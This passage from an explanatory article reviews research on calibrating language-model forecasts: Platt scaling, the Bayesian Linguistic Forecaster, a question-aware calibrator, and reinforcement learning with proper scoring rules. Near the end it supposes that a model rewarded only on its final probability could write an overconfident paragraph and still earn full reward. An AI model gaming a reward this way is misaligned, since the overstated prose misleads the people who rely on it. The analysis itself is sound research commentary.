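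A slope of √3 would probably have made those forecasts worse. It raises a 70% forecast to 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if more than about 76% of the events forecast at 70% happen. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the slope too closely to their own test. When they fitted the formula on an older set of questions, the score improved by 0.0036, about half the 0.0069 they got by fitting it on the test benchmark itself. Developers therefore need past forecasts from their own system, on similar questions, to determine which correction to use.

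### A forecaster that keeps a running summary

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, April 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). Its author is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the Murphy who split up the Brier score in 1973. A BLF agent can take up to ten steps, such as searching the web or looking up a price history. At each step it updates a short summary containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and any open questions. Five agents work separately on each question, and the system combines their forecasts.

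One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. An agent started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that renaming attempts usually fail. It rose to 65% when it learned that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed there for seven steps, then submitted 28% because WorldAtlas seemed to use fixed map images that take years to update. The other four agents missed this and averaged about 64%. WorldAtlas didn't make the change, so the five-agent average of 57% was much worse than the best agent's forecast, though better than a typical agent's.

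To see what the summary adds, Murphy ran the same agents without it on about 400 past ForecastBench questions. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

| Model | Score without the summary | Change with the summary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

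The summary helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, and didn't help GPT-5.4. It also brought the Gemini agents' forecasts closer together. The typical spread between Pro's five forecasts on market questions fell from 9 percentage points to 3, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. GPT-5.4 had the best score without the summary, so it may have been better at keeping track of a long search.

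The agents may not need much beyond the summary. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older search results and kept only the latest summary and search result. The score rose from 72.7 to 75.1 on 92 questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Shrinkage and recalibration by source

BLF combines forecasts by averaging the agents' log-odds and multiplying the result by a number that shrinks as the agents disagree more. This is Platt scaling with a separate slope for each question. If five agents average 80% but disagree widely, a multiplier of 0.5 would lower the forecast to 67%.

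Trusting the average less when the agents disagreed didn't help. When Murphy tuned the multiplier on past questions, the best value was 1, which means no shrinkage. Averaging log-odds did help when an agent failed to answer, which BLF records as 50%. If four agents give 95% and the fifth fails, the ordinary average drops to 86%, but the log-odds average drops only to 91%.

The last step recalibrates forecasts by question source. Platt scaling uses the same constant for every question, while BLF's version allows a different constant for each source and keeps the differences small unless the data support larger ones. Sources differ a lot in how often their questions resolve "yes". In ForecastBench, the rate was 58% for questions about share prices and 23% for questions about whether violent events in a country would increase.

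This didn't produce a detectable overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro either. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, the index rose by 1.0 point when the questions included a market price and by 1.8 when they didn't. Ordinary Platt scaling raised it by 0.7 and 1.5 points, respectively. Murphy suggests that a market price already keeps the forecasts reasonable, which leaves less to correct.

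Two other ideas failed. A supervising agent like AIA's did worse than a simple average in preliminary tests. Murphy also tried replacing the model's own updates with Bayes' rule. A model rated each search result twice from 0 to 10, for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The program added 0.5 to each rating to avoid zeros, then used their ratio to update the odds. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4, which would raise 50% to 77%. The updates worked best when the program weakened them so much that the same ratings raised 50% to only 61%, probably because search results often repeat each other. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, below the 70.4 that BLF's ordinary updates scored with the same evidence.

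The complete BLF still scored 3.4 points higher than a forecaster that uses no language model and submits the market price or the base rate. Most of the dependable gain came from questions built on public statistics. On market questions, its 2.3-point lead over the market price could be due to chance.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling adjusts every 70% forecast the same way, whether the question is about an election or a product launch. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator from Dai and colleagues, a small language model with a billion parameters, takes both the question and another model's forecast as input, so it can raise one 70% forecast and lower another.

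The calibrator gives a distribution of possible probabilities instead of a single number. The average is the new forecast, and the width shows how uncertain that forecast is. An average of 60% could come from a narrow distribution around 60% or a wide one from 30% to 90%. A single outcome isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts for each question.

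On Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, the calibrator's Brier score was 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. The calibrator also raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, while Platt scaling left it unchanged.

The new calibrator's advantage over Platt scaling was larger on 3,208 questions from Kalshi; neither method had been fitted on questions from that site. Platt scaling made Qwen3-32B's calibration worse on these questions, raising its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, while the new calibrator lowered it to 0.059. This is probably because Platt scaling's constant partly reflects how often events happened in the questions used to fit it, so it can make calibration worse on questions where "yes" is more or less common.

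### Training on events that have resolved

Researchers who fine-tuned a model on simulated series could show it the best possible forecast because they had written the rule that generated the numbers. For a real event, researchers know only whether it happened, but they can still train a model by scoring its forecasts with a proper scoring rule and using the score as a reward.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B. They used 7,076 questions based on news events, each with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. One question, from December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March. In the articles, an American official said that Ukraine had only "minor details" left to settle, while Russia ruled out major concessions.

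The model answers each question eight times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. For a simpler example with a group of four, suppose the answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the rewards are −0.64, −0.49, −0.36 and −0.25, with an average of about −0.44. Training makes the reasoning that led to 40% and 50% more likely and the reasoning that led to 20% and 30% less likely.

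A single question always favours forecasts closer to the outcome, so it may seem that training would push the model towards 0% and 100%. It doesn't, because similar questions pull in opposite directions. Suppose 30% of events of some kind happen and the model forecasts 40% for all of them. Under the Brier score, the strength of the pull is twice the distance to the outcome, so it is 1.2 upwards when the event happens and 0.8 downwards when it doesn't. The average pull is

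0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.20

and the forecasts drift down. At 30%, the average is 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so they stop there.

### Why the choice of scoring rule matters

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency, but the rules differ in how quickly the penalty grows as the forecast moves away from it. If a forecaster lowers an event's probability from 10% to 1% and the event then happens, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log penalty doubles from 2.30 to 4.61.

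The average pull can be calculated in general. For a forecast q and a true frequency p, it is

Brier: 2 × (p − q)

log: (p − q) / (q × (1 − q))

For an error of a given size, the Brier score's gradient with respect to the forecast probability is the same whatever the forecast. The log score's gradient is twice as large as the Brier score's at 50% and about fifty times as large at 1%. A model trained for a limited time could therefore correct its extreme forecasts sooner with the log score.

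Turtel and colleagues compared five rules, each in a separate training run of 200 steps. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which varies about as smoothly as the Brier score, and two rules named after the beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities. Beta(8,8) puts most weight on errors near 50% and hardly distinguishes 1% from 10%. These are the results on 965 new questions:

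| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The event happened in 28.5% of these questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's score was 9% better than that, and the Brier-trained model's score was 19% better.

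The Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier score and the log-trained model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but only the second result looks at all dependable. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both kinds of training three times, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and still had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066). However, the worst log-trained model had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained one.

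The two rewards seem to improve forecasts in different ways. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each gain came from less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about the outcomes, and less random noise. Both rewards improved forecasts mostly by reducing bias, but the Brier reward also added information, mainly, while the log reward mainly reduced noise. The repeated runs showed the same difference. Averaging many answers also reduces noise, so the Brier reward may be better for a system like AIA, and the log reward may be better for someone who asks the model only once.

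### Is training better than a formula?

If most of the gain came from reducing bias, recalibrating the original model with a simple formula might have achieved much of it. Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models only with the original model, without recalibrating it.

Dai and colleagues compared training with recalibration, using an earlier model from the same group, a Qwen3-32B trained with a log reward. It scored 0.137 on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, while the original Qwen3-32B scored 0.158. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve, also brought the original to 0.137 without any training. The trained model was slightly better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.662.

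Its calibration didn't carry over to Kalshi, where its ECE was 0.159, compared with 0.097 for the original model. Good calibration on one set of yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. But another trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was better calibrated on Kalshi than its original, so training doesn't always worsen calibration there.

### Does calibration carry over to ordinary prose?

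These four studies score only probabilities for yes-or-no events, and none tests whether the improvement carries over to ordinary prose. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations and advice, and a model that has learned to give a ceasefire a 30% chance of holding might still write "the ceasefire is likely to hold" when someone asks about the war. Alur and colleagues say that even numerical and conditional forecasts would need considerable further work.

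Recalibration changes only the probability, because the formula acts on that number after the model has finished writing. If AIA's agents write an explanation that fits a 70% chance, Platt scaling raises the number to 81% but leaves the explanation unchanged.

The reward in Turtel and colleagues' experiment depends only on the final probability, so a model could write an overconfident paragraph, end it with a sensible number and receive the full reward. Training could still change the prose, because it makes some lines of reasoning more common. Instructions to calibrate the claims in a research report directly target the wording, and they reduced overstatement when the model also had the full documents.

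A test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could ask a model open questions about future events before and after training, without asking for a numerical probability. Readers who don't know which version wrote each answer would estimate the probability it conveys. The researchers would score those estimates once the outcomes were known. They would also need to check how far each version goes beyond its sources when summarizing finished studies.
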